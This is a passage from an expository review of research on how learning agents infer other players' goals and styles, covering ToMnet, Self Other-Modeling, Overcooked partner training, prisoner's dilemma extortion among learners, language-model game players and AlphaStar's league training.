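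ToMnet passes the new-situation test here, because a habit such as walking north is a poor basis for predicting an agent's path once its favourite object has moved. Its predictions also allowed for goals that were out of reach. In one maze, it predicted that an agent that preferred the pink object would take the blue one if stuck in a chamber, since this would end the episode and avoid the penalty for further steps. But ToMnet had trained on widely varied mazes, so the new maze was a familiar kind of problem. Geoff Bird of Oxford University has argued that generalising an individual's traits across contexts is the core of theory of mind, according to Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) in *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of workshop papers.

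In another version, a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for each step and usually took the closest object. When ToMnet was shown an agent making a long trip to the orange object, it predicted that the agent would go to orange again from anywhere in the next maze. If the agent had instead taken the green object when that was the closest, ToMnet assigned a higher probability to the agent taking a nearby object next time. This prediction reflected the ambiguity of a short walk to the green object, which could mean that the agent prefers green or that it avoids long walks.

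### Goals and styles in one embedding

Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained 240 agents by reinforcement learning, half for training ToMnet and half for testing it. Some agents were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Each had one of four favourite objects. The embedding now had eight numbers, and the researchers could see little structure in it until they added an *information bottleneck*, a penalty on how much information the embedding carries. Training then keeps only information that improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. With the bottleneck, two of the numbers represented the kind of agent, two represented its favourite object, and the other four carried no information.

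The embeddings of blind agents revealed nothing about their favourite objects, because blind agents with different favourites behaved alike, as opponents A and C did in the early-attack game. ToMnet's embeddings contained styles as well as goals, since they also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one exploring mazes clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

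When Rabinowitz and colleagues varied how far the agents could see, the part of ToMnet's embedding that represented favourite objects had the same arrangement for all the sighted agents. This meets most of the requirements of the same-goal test, but the test also requires an unfamiliar style, and the test agents were new networks of kinds already included in ToMnet's training.

The main experiments do not include the same-style test, in which agents with different favourites return to a maze where they act alike. ToMnet could probably still distinguish such agents, because the character embedding comes from earlier mazes and stays fixed during the current one.

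ToMnet predicts behaviour but does not play, so the editing test can apply only to its predictions. When Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the prediction net the average embedding of each exploring group in turn, the predicted direction of exploration changed. The predictions therefore depend on the embedding, but this comparison tested exploration style rather than goals.

Another experiment tested whether ToMnet took account of what an agent had seen. Each agent had to visit a certain square before taking its favourite object, and in 10% of cases the objects swapped places when the agent reached that square. An agent that was too far away to see the swap tended to go back to where it had last seen its favourite. ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, including the swap, yet it correctly predicted that the agent would go back, even when its training had included no swaps.

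An observer that had learned only "this agent goes to the blue object" would have predicted that the agent would walk to the object's new location. To get the answer right, ToMnet needed some information about what the agent could react to. It might have learned a general rule that distant changes have little effect on an agent's next move. That would be consistent with its failure to learn a sharp limit to each agent's vision. In a later version, the agents reported where they believed the objects were. ToMnet learned to predict these reports, but only because the researchers supplied them as labels during training.

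All of these results depend on training ToMnet to predict, because estimating an agent's favourite object improves ToMnet's predictions in a new maze whether or not the estimate would lead to a better move. ToMnet also observes the whole maze and every action, and no one has a reason to mislead it. Rabinowitz and colleagues say an important next step is to put such a network inside agents that have to act.

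### Inferring a goal from one's own policy

An agent can also infer another player's goal by using its own policy as a model. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call their version Self Other-Modeling, or SOM. The agent's network takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the other player's goal, and returns a probability for each action. To improve the estimate, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position and looks for the goal that best explains what that player did:

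$$\tilde z_{\text{other}} = \arg\max_z \log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{other}} \mid s_{\text{other}}, z, z_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{other}}$ is the other player's action, $s_{\text{other}}$ is the game from that player's position, $z$ is a possible goal, $z_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own goal and $\theta$ is the set of weights in the agent's network. If the agent would have gone left to collect orange coins, and the other player goes left, the agent's estimate of that player's goal moves towards orange. After each action, the agent adjusts its previous estimate in several small steps. The weights stay fixed until the match ends.

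In the coin game, two players share a grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each has a goal colour that the other doesn't know. Both receive the same score, which is the square of the number of coins they collect between them in one player's colour, plus the square of the number in the other's, minus the square of the number in the third colour. For example, if the goals are orange and cyan, four orange, four cyan and two red coins score 16 + 16 − 4 = 28. Replacing one cyan coin with a red one lowers the score to 16 + 9 − 9 = 16.

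SOM agents collected significantly more coins in their partner's colour than in the useless third colour. Raileanu and colleagues compared them with agents that learned to predict the partner's next action, much as the type encoders in some ad hoc teamwork systems do. These agents chose the correct action from five options about half the time, but they collected as many useless coins as coins in their partner's colour, so predicting actions had not given them a usable estimate of the partner's goal.

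Networks trained to predict actions can still represent goals, as ToMnet did. But ToMnet could draw on the same agent's behaviour in several mazes, while a player in the coin game makes only ten moves before the goals change. SOM also has a large advantage because its designers supply the list of possible goals and a place in the network for the estimate.

In a second game, the players compete for ingredients, and usually only one can finish its recipe. SOM won about 75% to 80% of games against the comparison agents but lost by a large margin to an agent that knew its opponent's true goal. In a third game, one player has to stand on a switch to open the door to the other's goal. SOM's advantage was smaller there, partly because each agent had to learn both roles before it could use its own policy to understand a partner in either one.

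Across the three games, SOM identified the other player's goal in about 60% to 80% of matches. Raileanu and colleagues counted an estimate as correct only if it stayed right until the end of the match, which excludes lucky guesses along the way. In the coin and recipe games, SOM reached 80% of its correct estimates within five steps.

SOM is designed to attribute goals to the other player, so the tests can only measure how well it does so. The same-goal test is likely to be the hardest, because SOM assumes that the other player pursues a goal the way the agent itself would. It could therefore mistake a partner who collects orange coins by an odd route for one who wants cyan coins. Raileanu and colleagues leave tests with new agents, and with players unlike the agent itself, to future work.

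The researchers did not run the same-style test either. They changed the layout between matches, but the goals changed too, so the agent never had to carry an estimate of one player's goal into a new layout. They also did not run the editing test, which would overwrite a correct goal with a wrong one, but there is some indirect evidence that the agent uses its estimate. Increasing the number of adjustments after each action from one to five improved performance in the coin game by 6.9%, and the estimates generally became more accurate.

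### Scoring behaviour against possible tasks

Some ad hoc teamwork methods infer a partner's goal without assuming that the partner shares the agent's policy. Mirsky and colleagues describe a method by Wang and colleagues that takes each possible task in turn and calculates how suboptimal the partner's behaviour would be if that were its task. In general terms, such a score can be written as

$$L_g = \sum_t \left[\max_a Q_g(s_t, a) - Q_g(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

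where $Q_g(s_t, a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s_t$ to someone pursuing goal $g$, and $a_t$ is what the partner did. A partner loses nothing by taking the best action for its goal, so the true goal should have a low score.

Suppose a wall separates the partner from a red prey, and the path around it takes eight steps, starting to the west. A blue prey is five steps to the east. The partner takes one step west. If it is pursuing the red prey, it has lost no steps. If it is pursuing the blue prey, it has lost two, because it is now six steps away when it could have been four. After three steps west, it has lost no steps if it is pursuing the red prey and six if it is pursuing the blue.

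If its list includes the partner's goal, such a method should pass the new-situation test, because it can recalculate the best actions for any layout it can model. It treats partners alike when they take different but equally good routes to the same goal, as the same-goal test requires. Two goals that fit the partner's actions equally well stay tied until the partner does something that fits one better. If the agent keeps the scores when the partner returns to a situation where the goals look alike, it also passes the same-style test.

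These predictions depend on the partner being reasonably competent. A clumsy partner can look bad at every task, and a partner that makes systematic mistakes can seem to have a different goal. Mirsky and colleagues also describe a method by Melo and Sardinha that identifies both the task and the partner's strategy, and assumes the partner has only limited rationality.

### Partners with hidden rewards

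*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows what can happen when every training partner pursues the same reward. In its example, an Overcooked kitchen accepts onion soup and tomato soup. The tomatoes are farther away, so every partner in a conventional training population learned to make only onion soup, and so did an agent trained with them. When the agent met a partner who preferred tomatoes, it added onions to the tomato soup, which made the soup worthless.

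Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, trains pairs of players in which one pursues the game's reward and the other a hidden reward. The hidden reward is a sum of events, such as picking up an ingredient or delivering a soup, with randomly drawn weights. This produces partners with varied preferences, including some that make the team less efficient. The final agent then trains with these partners to earn as much of the game's reward as it can.

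Yu and colleagues prove that for any policy that does not adapt to the other player, there is a hidden reward that makes it an equilibrium strategy. Even a hidden reward that is always zero does this, because every policy then earns the partner the same amount and is therefore optimal. The theorem supports using hidden rewards to generate many kinds of behaviour, but a reward function that fits a partner's behaviour is no evidence that the partner has a goal.

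One policy can also be optimal under many rewards. Yu and colleagues found that random reward weights often produced similar policies, which slowed training without helping the agent. They therefore count how often each partner causes each kind of event and keep a set of partners with different counts. This selection makes sense if the aim is to earn reward, but it tends to remove partners that have different goals yet act alike, which a researcher would need for the same-style test.

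When paired with models of human players, scripted partners and real people, the resulting agent earned more than the comparison agents, and the real people also rated it the most helpful. These results show the value of including different preferences in the population, but they don't settle any of the four tests. An agent could help someone who prefers tomatoes by estimating the preference or by picking up whichever ingredient the person last picked up. To tell the two apart, a researcher could let the agent watch a partner make tomato soup, then move both to a new kitchen and see which ingredient the agent prepares for before the partner has touched anything.

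### Intention labels from the environment

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, also train partners with randomly altered rewards in Overcooked. Their agent has several specialised policies and chooses one by predicting what its partner intends to do. The method first sorts the training partners into groups according to how well they work with one another's usual teammates. For two pairs of players, A and B, the similarity is

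$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2) + J(B_1,B_2)}$$

where $J$ is the average return of the two players in brackets. If each original pair earns 100 and each mixed pair earns 80, the similarity is 160/200, or 0.8. A clustering algorithm uses these scores to form the groups, and the researchers train one policy to cooperate with each group.

To recognise a new partner's group, Ni and colleagues train one network on each group and another on all the groups together. The networks predict which of 44 labels, supplied by the environment, describes the partner's intention, such as picking up an onion from the pile or delivering a dish. During a match, the agent compares the general network's predictions with those of each group's network. It then uses the policy trained for the group whose network gives the closest predictions.

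In six of seven kitchens, the agent did at least as well as a single policy trained with all the partners when the players could see everything. When they could not, it did so in all seven. The partners in these tests were new and had trained with different reward functions. Removing the step that chooses a policy made the results worse, so the agent benefits from its estimate of the partner's group. Removing that step is a rough version of the editing test, but it concerns the partner's group rather than a goal.

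The groups don't have to match the partners' goals. Two partners who both want to deliver as much soup as possible may end up in different groups because they get in the way of each other's usual teammates. Partners with different hidden rewards may end up together because they work well with the same teammates. Ni and colleagues also used the method in a signalling game where one player sees a number and sends a letter, and the other has to guess the number. The players share a goal and differ only in which letter they use for each number, and the method still worked better than a single policy once the population was large enough.

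The intention labels describe a partner's next use of the game's "interact" button, so they are closer to short-term subgoals than preferences. A partner who wants to deliver soup and one who just likes handling onions could receive the same label as they approach the onion pile. Ni and colleagues also tried choosing a policy by predicting the partner's six basic actions, such as moving left or right, instead of the 44 labels. Average performance was similar, though the intention labels did somewhat better.

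The main experiments do not include the same-style test. They also do not include the same-goal test, because the new partners differ in both rewards and behaviour. The experiments cover seven kitchens, but they do not have the agent identify a partner in one kitchen and then predict what that partner will do in another.

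## Behaviour when the opponent's identity is hidden, revealed or unfamiliar

Researchers can also study an agent's estimate of its opponent without examining the network's internals. They can compare how the agent plays when it is told who its opponent is, when it is not told, and when it faces an opponent it has never met. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) did this with the iterated prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents learned to cooperate with each other only when they had to work out whom they were facing.

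### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Each match has 100 rounds, and in each round both players choose at the same time.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | Both get 1 | Agent gets −1, opponent gets 2 |
| Agent defects | Agent gets 2, opponent gets −1 | Both get 0 |

With these payoffs, a player who cooperates scores one point less in that round, and the other player scores two more. Cooperating can still raise a player's total over many rounds if it makes the opponent more likely to cooperate later.

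In training, a learning agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent. A fixed opponent had one probability of cooperating in the first round and four for later rounds, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. All five were drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced, but it had a recurrent memory of the whole match.

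The best response varies a good deal between fixed opponents. A simple opponent might look only at the agent's last move, cooperating with probability $p$ if the agent cooperated and $q$ if it defected. Against this opponent, always cooperating earns the agent about $2p - 1$ per round, and always defecting earns about $2q$. Cooperating is better when $p - q$ is more than 1/2, as it is for tit for tat, where $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. If $p$ and $q$ are random, this is true only one time in eight, so the agent should usually defect, but it has to find out whether its opponent is one of the exceptions.

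The agent needs to estimate four unknown probabilities, one for how often the opponent cooperates after each possible outcome of a round. Each is like the unknown bias of a coin, so the rule from the coin experiments applies. If the opponent has cooperated after five of six rounds of mutual cooperation, the estimate for that outcome is (5 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 0.75. The agent also has to cooperate now and then, or it will never see how the opponent replies to cooperation.

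Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. One was A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict whole matches, including the agent's own moves. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds into the future, and then picks its move with probability

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\, e^{\beta \hat{Q}(x, a)}$$

where $x$ is the match so far, $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to move $a$, and $\hat{Q}$ is the average simulated reward after that move. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.01, so a move worth ten more points in simulation becomes only about 11% more likely relative to the alternative. The agent improves gradually, over 30 cycles of playing matches and retraining the network on them.

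With both algorithms, agents trained only against fixed opponents moved to the best response within the match when tested against particular strategies.

### Revealing the opponent

With the full mix of opponents, both algorithms produced learners that cooperated with one another. Weis and colleagues then tested two changes separately, and each led to mutual defection. In one experiment, they gave the agent a description of its opponent at the start of each match. This description contained the logarithms of a fixed opponent's five probabilities, or a row of zeros if the opponent was another learner. In the other, they kept the opponent's identity hidden but removed the fixed opponents, so the learners met only each other.

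Self-interested agents often defect when they learn only against each other. It is more surprising that agents did worse with extra information, since they could have ignored it.

Removing the fixed opponents also changed the predictive algorithm's initial training, which makes the comparison imperfect. Its network normally starts by learning from 200,000 matches between random fixed players, and the researchers replaced these with random moves. But the A2C agents, which had no such initial training, defected too.

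### How adaptation leads to extortion

Weis and colleagues suggest this happens because an opponent can steer an agent that adapts. Suppose the opponent never cooperates after the agent has defected, and cooperates 80% of the time after the agent has cooperated. An agent that always defects soon earns nothing, while one that always cooperates earns 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 per round, so cooperating every time is the best response. The opponent then earns 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 per round, twice as much as the agent and more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

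Game theorists call this *extortion*. It works only on players who respond to incentives, so an agent that always defected would be immune. An agent trained on random fixed opponents is vulnerable because the extorter in this example could be one of those opponents, and the agent has learned to cooperate with players like it.

To test this, the researchers froze an agent that had trained only with fixed opponents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, earning an average reward of about 0.9 with the predictive algorithm and about 1.25 with A2C. The A2C agent's play was less regular, and the researchers suspect it had found a more complicated way to exploit its opponent.

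They then trained two extorters against each other. If both followed the 80% rule exactly, they would eventually defect in the same round and never cooperate again. But each would gain by cooperating more, since steady cooperation earns 0.6 per round against such a player and defection earns nothing. Real agents can respond to this incentive by adapting during the match and through weight updates during training. In the experiment, cooperation rose both within matches and over training. The result was less stable with A2C, where pairs moved towards cooperation at first but in some training runs fell back into mutual defection.

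Three processes happen together in the mixed population. Matches against fixed opponents reward the agent for adapting. Adapting leaves it open to extortion by other learners, and when learners try to extort each other, they end up cooperating.

Revealing the opponent breaks this chain. An agent that receives its opponent's probabilities doesn't need to watch how the opponent plays, and it can tell from the row of zeros that it is facing a learner. It can then keep a separate policy for learners, so its matches against fixed opponents no longer give it a reason to adapt when it faces a learner.

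But the description tells the agent both whether its opponent is fixed and, if so, what the opponent's probabilities are. An experimenter could separate the effects of these by telling the agent only whether it faces a learner. If the learners still ended up defecting, cooperation would depend on the agent being unable to tell learners from fixed opponents at the start of a match.

### Opponents without goals

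A fixed opponent in this game is a set of five random numbers and has no goal, so identifying it cannot mean attributing a goal to it. An agent that knows the five numbers knows all there is to know about how the opponent will play. Yu and colleagues' theorem about hidden rewards implies that a reward could be invented to fit the opponent's behaviour, but the agent would gain nothing from it.

The learners have a goal in the relevant sense, since training shapes them to earn points. The main experiments do not test whether the agent represents learners differently from fixed opponents. An appendix gives more relevant evidence by recording play within matches from partway through training. Against other learners, agents of both types began by trying to extort, then cooperation increased later in the match. Against fixed opponents whose strategy was unlike tit for tat, the agents mostly defected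 once they had identified the opponent.

The agents therefore treated learners differently from most fixed opponents. But they could have done this by sorting opponents according to whether they return cooperation, which would put a learner in the same group as tit for tat. Weis and colleagues did not probe the agents' memories for anything more specific about learners.

### Strangers in four games

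Agents that train only with each other can fail with other partners, as Matiisen and colleagues' agents did with partners who always went to a fixed landmark. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) measured how much a larger training population helps. They trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents in four games, and populations of sixteen in one of those games. They then mixed agents from different populations and recorded how well the agents did.

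They first checked that larger populations were more varied. Their measure, *expected action variation*, estimates how likely two randomly chosen members are to act differently in the same situation. It runs from 0, when all members act alike, to 1, when no two choose the same action. It increased with population size in every game, even though they did nothing to encourage variety except add agents.

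The effect on performance depended on the game.

| Game | Players | Effect of a larger training population |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch: gather apples without using them up | 6 | None detected |
| Traffic Navigation: reach a destination without collisions | 8 | None detected |
| Overcooked: cook and deliver soup together | 2 | Higher reward |
| Capture the Flag: two against two | 4 | Elo rating rose from 751 to 1,145 |

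Elo ratings predict how often one side will beat another. On the standard scale, a side that leads by 394 points is expected to win about 91% of the time. In Capture the Flag, adding a second agent raised the rating to 936 and accounted for nearly half of the improvement. Going from eight agents to sixteen added only 22 points.

The difference between games may arise because knowing the other players matters more in some than in others. A driver in Traffic Navigation has to avoid collisions whoever is coming the other way. In Overcooked, the best action depends heavily on which jobs the partner is doing. McKee and colleagues did not test this explanation, though it would fit the theory that training rewards an agent for distinguishing players only when its best response to them differs. They point out that their measure counts differences in action, and different actions can have the same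 result, so a population can vary in ways that don't matter.

Their results also do not show that the more successful agents adapted to their co-players. In Capture the Flag, an agent from a large population may simply have become a better player by facing more kinds of attack.

Training in varied environments can also help an agent coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Jha and colleagues trained a single agent by self-play in many automatically generated environments, and its coordination with such partners improved. Partner variety could not have caused the improvement, because the agent had practised only with itself.

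### Partners written by a language model

The partners in a training population may differ in small movements while doing the same job. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by asking a large language model to describe different ways of playing, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot, and then to write a program for each. The model also used records of play to judge whether the programs matched their descriptions. The researchers trained an agent with these partners and tested it with scripted partners they had designed separately, without a language model.

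They compared their agent with four others, each trained by an established method, in four cooperative games. Theirs had the highest average reward in all four. It also scored highest with its most difficult partner, though by very different margins. In a game where two players have to meet at the same landmark, it scored 1.41 and the next best agent 1.40. In Overcooked it scored 31.2 and the next best 11.2, but its standard deviation across five training runs was 44.6, so some runs must have scored far below the average.

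The Overcooked agent also divided its work differently from the comparison agents. Putting onions in the pot made up 26% of the jobs it completed, averaged over the unfamiliar partners, compared with zero for an agent trained with self-play partners and 68% for another comparison agent. An even average doesn't show that an agent adapts, since it could do a bit of everything with every partner. However, Teiletche and colleagues also show recorded matches in which their agent takes different roles with different partners. As with Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent, some of this could be a response to the state of the kitchen rather than to the partner.

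### Language models against unfamiliar opponents

Language models can carry information about an opponent from one game to the next by writing notes. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to play three games in a row against the same opponent, without telling it which opponent it faced. After each game, the model wrote a note about what had gone wrong and what to try next. Its reward for a game was the improvement over the previous game, which encouraged it to use the early games to learn.

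In tic-tac-toe, the training opponents included a search program, players with favourite patterns and players who moved at random. By the last game of a series, the trained model beat the search program 67.2% of the time, compared with 41.4% for a model trained with the same algorithm but without the series. Against a much stronger version of the program, not used in training, its share of draws rose from 81.2% to 100%.

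This is good evidence that the model improves from game to game, but weak evidence that it identifies its opponent. Correct play in tic-tac-toe guarantees at least a draw against any opponent, so the model could have reached 100% by correcting its own mistakes. One of the notes that Yang and colleagues reproduce contains the model's criticism of its own invalid moves and a plan to start in the centre next time, which is sound advice against any opponent. A better test would use unfamiliar opponents with different weaknesses, so that the moves that exploit one opponent are bad moves against another.

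Training against a single opponent can also carry over to a new one. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes models that learned not to leak the private information of the person they represent. One of them, trained against only one other language model, kept 86.5% of its improvement when it faced a different one. Keeping secrets works against most opponents, so the model had little need to identify the one it faced.

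In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) measured how well a language model plays separately from how well it predicts its opponent's moves. In their game, a seeker and a hider each choose one of two places. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The opponents are programs that reason to a known depth. The simplest learns how often the language model picks each place, while the more advanced ones assume that the model is trying to learn about them. Because the researchers run the programs, they know the exact probability of each move the opponent could make next.

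Training on recorded matches raised one model's average score as a seeker from −13.5 to 2.3 in 50 rounds against one of the advanced programs. The model may still have predicted the program inaccurately, because a seeker can choose well with very poor estimates. For example, it should go to the first place whether it estimates the probability that the opponent will choose that place at 0.51 or 0.99.

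The researchers also trained a model to state the probability of the opponent's next move. Its mean squared error was 0.012 when they gave it the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when they withheld this information. They then trained the model further, leaving the information out of half of the examples. On new matches without the information, this model had an error of 0.034, compared with 0.049 for a model that had always received it in training. As in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always receives the opponent's identity has less need to learn to infer it. The improvement did not extend to every opponent, and predictions of the simplest program became worse.

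Even a much larger model, GPT-5.4, was better at using information about its opponent than at inferring it. When Xie and colleagues asked it to estimate what the opponent believed about its next move and then choose an action, it picked the better action 66.7% of the time. When they replaced its estimate with the opponent's true belief, this rose to 96.3%.

In negotiation, a player's type, in Harsanyi's original sense, includes its preferences, so estimating them should help. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small language model to infer the other side's preferences, act, and then predict the other side's next move. Training on all three steps worked better than training on the actions alone. However, only the accuracy of the next-move predictions, not that of the inferred preferences, was related to how well negotiations went.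 This shows that an agent's success in bargaining is a poor guide to whether it knows what the other side wants, but it doesn't rule out goal attribution, since the model may still have used preferences to make its predictions.

### What a difference in play can establish

The clearest behavioural evidence comes from putting an agent in the same situation against each of two opponents who behaved differently earlier in the match. If the agent acts differently and everything else is the same, information about the opponent must have affected its decision, which a probe alone can't establish. Switching partners mid-match, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did, gives similar evidence if the experimenter can rule out changes in the surroundings.

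But an agent can behave the same way under different descriptions of its opponent, whether the opponent is a simple program or a professional StarCraft player looking for weaknesses. Suppose an agent has played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat and another 50 against a learner that cooperates because this earns it points, and both opponents have cooperated throughout. The agent will do well to keep cooperating with each, whether it has noted that they return cooperation or has worked out that the learner cooperates to earn points.

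The experimenter could separate these possibilities by announcing that, from round 51, the opponent will lose three points instead of one each time it cooperates. Mutual cooperation would then leave the opponent with a net loss of one point per round, so a player trying to gain points should stop cooperating. Tit for tat would continue as before, because its moves do not depend on payoffs. An agent that attributes goals should therefore defect against the learner in round 51, before seeing its next move, and keep cooperating with tit for tat. This test would not work on Weis and colleagues' agents as they are, because the payoffs never changed during their training. The learners might keep cooperating as they had learned to, and an agent that expected this would be right.

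## StarCraft leagues and other large game systems

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and a match contains thousands of actions. Liu and colleagues computed an exact posterior for five-card goofspiel and compared it with their agent's estimate, but no one can do that for a game as large as StarCraft II. Researchers have to judge what AlphaStar has learned about its opponents from its training, its network's inputs and its play.

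DeepMind first trained a network to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded matches, and then had copies of it improve by playing one another in a league. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes three kinds of learning agent. *Main agents* are the ones DeepMind wanted to use after training, *main exploiters* look for weaknesses in the main agents, and *league exploiters* look for weaknesses shared by the whole league. StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with its own units and buildings, and the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. The twelve agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players, nearly all of them frozen copies.

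| Agent | Opponents in training | When it adds a frozen copy to the league | Chance of a reset afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35%), all past players (50%), past main exploiters and main players it can no longer beat (15%) | At regular intervals | None |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some matches against their past versions while it wins less than 20% of the time | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of matches, or after a time limit | 100% |
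| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of matches, or after a time limit | 25% |

A reset returns an agent to the network trained to imitate people. Main exploiters always reset after saving a copy, so each new search for a weakness may lead to a different strategy. That strategy only has to beat the main agents and may lose to many other players.

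The exploiters made the main agents stronger. In a smaller experiment with one race and one map, main agents trained in a league without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

### Choosing opponents by difficulty

If an agent picked its opponents evenly from hundreds of past players, it would spend most of its time beating weak ones. DeepMind's answer is *prioritised fictitious self-play*. An agent $A$ meets a past player $B$ with probability

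$$P(B) = \frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

where the sum covers all the candidate opponents. The usual choice of $f$ is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which is zero for opponents that the agent always beats and largest for those it always loses to. Suppose an agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its matches against three past players, and $p = 2$. It will then play about 1% of its matches against the first, 28% against the second and 71% against the third.

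An agent learns little from losing to a far stronger player, so main exploiters and struggling main agents use $f(x) = x(1-x)$ instead, which favours opponents of about their own level. With the same three players, the shares become 18%, 50% and 32%.

To measure forgetting, DeepMind recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own earlier versions and averaged this over training. The average was 46% for an agent trained by self-play alone and about 70% for agents that also played against past players.

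The mix of training opponents acts as an agent's prior. Prioritised fictitious self-play makes a main agent's prior pessimistic, because the agent faces the opponents it handles worst more often than it would if opponents were drawn evenly from the league. DeepMind describes the usual weighting function $f$ as a smooth approximation to maximising the agent's worst result instead of its average result.

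### What the league's agents are trying to do

"Exploiter" names a role in training. Like every other agent in the league, an exploiter receives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It searches for weaknesses only because of the opponents it plays. Since all the agents share the same goal, an agent that meets an exploiter in a match only has to work out the exploiter's plan.

The closest thing to a second goal in the league is a statistic called $z$, which describes a strategy taken from a human match. It lists, in order, the first 20 buildings and units the player made, and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the match. In many training matches, DeepMind gave a main agent a randomly chosen $z$ and rewarded it for following the strategy as well as for winning. Part of the reward for following the strategy depends on the edit distance between the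 agent's build order and the human player's, which is the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other.

DeepMind used $z$ to keep the agents trying strategies they would otherwise have abandoned. A player that has learned only to fight on the ground will do worse at first if it builds flying units, and is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of actions needed to use them well. A suitable $z$ gives the agent a reason to keep practising with flying units despite the early losses.

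The statistic $z$ describes the agent's own plan, not its opponent. But it also affects what other agents face, because the same network plays differently with a different $z$. DeepMind used this to make 17 test opponents that each always followed one strategy. One used a cannon rush, secretly building cannon towers next to the enemy base early in the match. The main agents improved against these opponents during training, although the opponents were not part of the league.

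### What AlphaStar sees of its opponent

AlphaStar's policy receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with their owner, type, position and health. Enemy units appear in the list only if AlphaStar's own units can see them, and the list leaves out most details of any outside the camera view. The policy also receives the opponent's chosen race and any upgrades that a human player would know about. It does not receive the opponent's name, $z$ or role in the league, so any estimate of the opponent would have to come from what AlphaStar has seen so far in the match. A deep LSTM carries information forward from earlier in the match.

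In training, AlphaStar also has a value function, a network that predicts the result of the match. If a match goes better than the value function predicted, training makes the agent's recent actions more likely. DeepMind gave the value function the opponent's observations as well as the agent's. Suppose the opponent has a large army that the agent can't see. The value function has the army in its input and already predicts a loss, so when the army attacks, training doesn't penalize the actions the agent took just before.

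In an experiment with fixed opponents, agents won 82% of their matches on average when the value function had the extra information about the opponent's hidden army, and 22% when it did not. The policy never receives this information, and AlphaStar does not use the value function in real matches. The information therefore affects how the agent learns, but the agent still has to scout for the hidden army or guess.

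### Recognising an exploiter or playing safe

An agent can withstand exploiters by recognising each one's plan in time to answer it, or by playing a strategy that does reasonably well against every plan. With the win rates from the earlier StarCraft example, a player who always recognises the opponent in time wins 80% of games against the rusher and 70% against the bluffer. A player who defends at random in five games out of nine wins 53% against either one, but cannot be fooled because it ignores what the opponent does.

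DeepMind's training favours safe strategies because it concentrates on each agent's worst results. DeepMind also favoured safe strategies in December 2018, when it chose agents from a preliminary version of AlphaStar to play two professionals. It drew them from the league's Nash equilibrium, the mixture of players that is hardest to exploit, and did not use the same agent twice. A professional who had learned one agent's habits could then face a different one. AlphaStar won all ten games, though one of the professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, later beat a prototype that had to move its camera as people do.

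The final agents' success in online ranked matches is little evidence of how they would cope with an opponent who had studied them. The agents played from anonymous accounts, and DeepMind stopped one round of testing early when players worked out that they were facing AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* acknowledges that these matches do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is in repeated play.

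DeepMind reports that the main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and takes this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, saw the same decline in their own version of AlphaStar, but suspect that the exploiters were no longer good enough at searching. As the main agents improve, it gets harder for an exploiter that starts from human play to find a strategy that beats them, so the main agents may still have weaknesses that the exploiters miss.

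Huang and colleagues note that some strong human players easily beat AlphaStar in its published online matches with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. They say that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively in these matches and lacked information about what its opponent was doing. This is their impression of the recordings, since they don't count its scouting trips. The losses are still informative because AlphaStar had improved against DeepMind's test opponents, which included a cannon rusher. Cannon rushes had also appeared early in the preliminary league, before the agents moved on to less risky strategies. An agent may learn to beat the versions of a strategy that appear in its league without learning to recognise the strategy when a person plays it.

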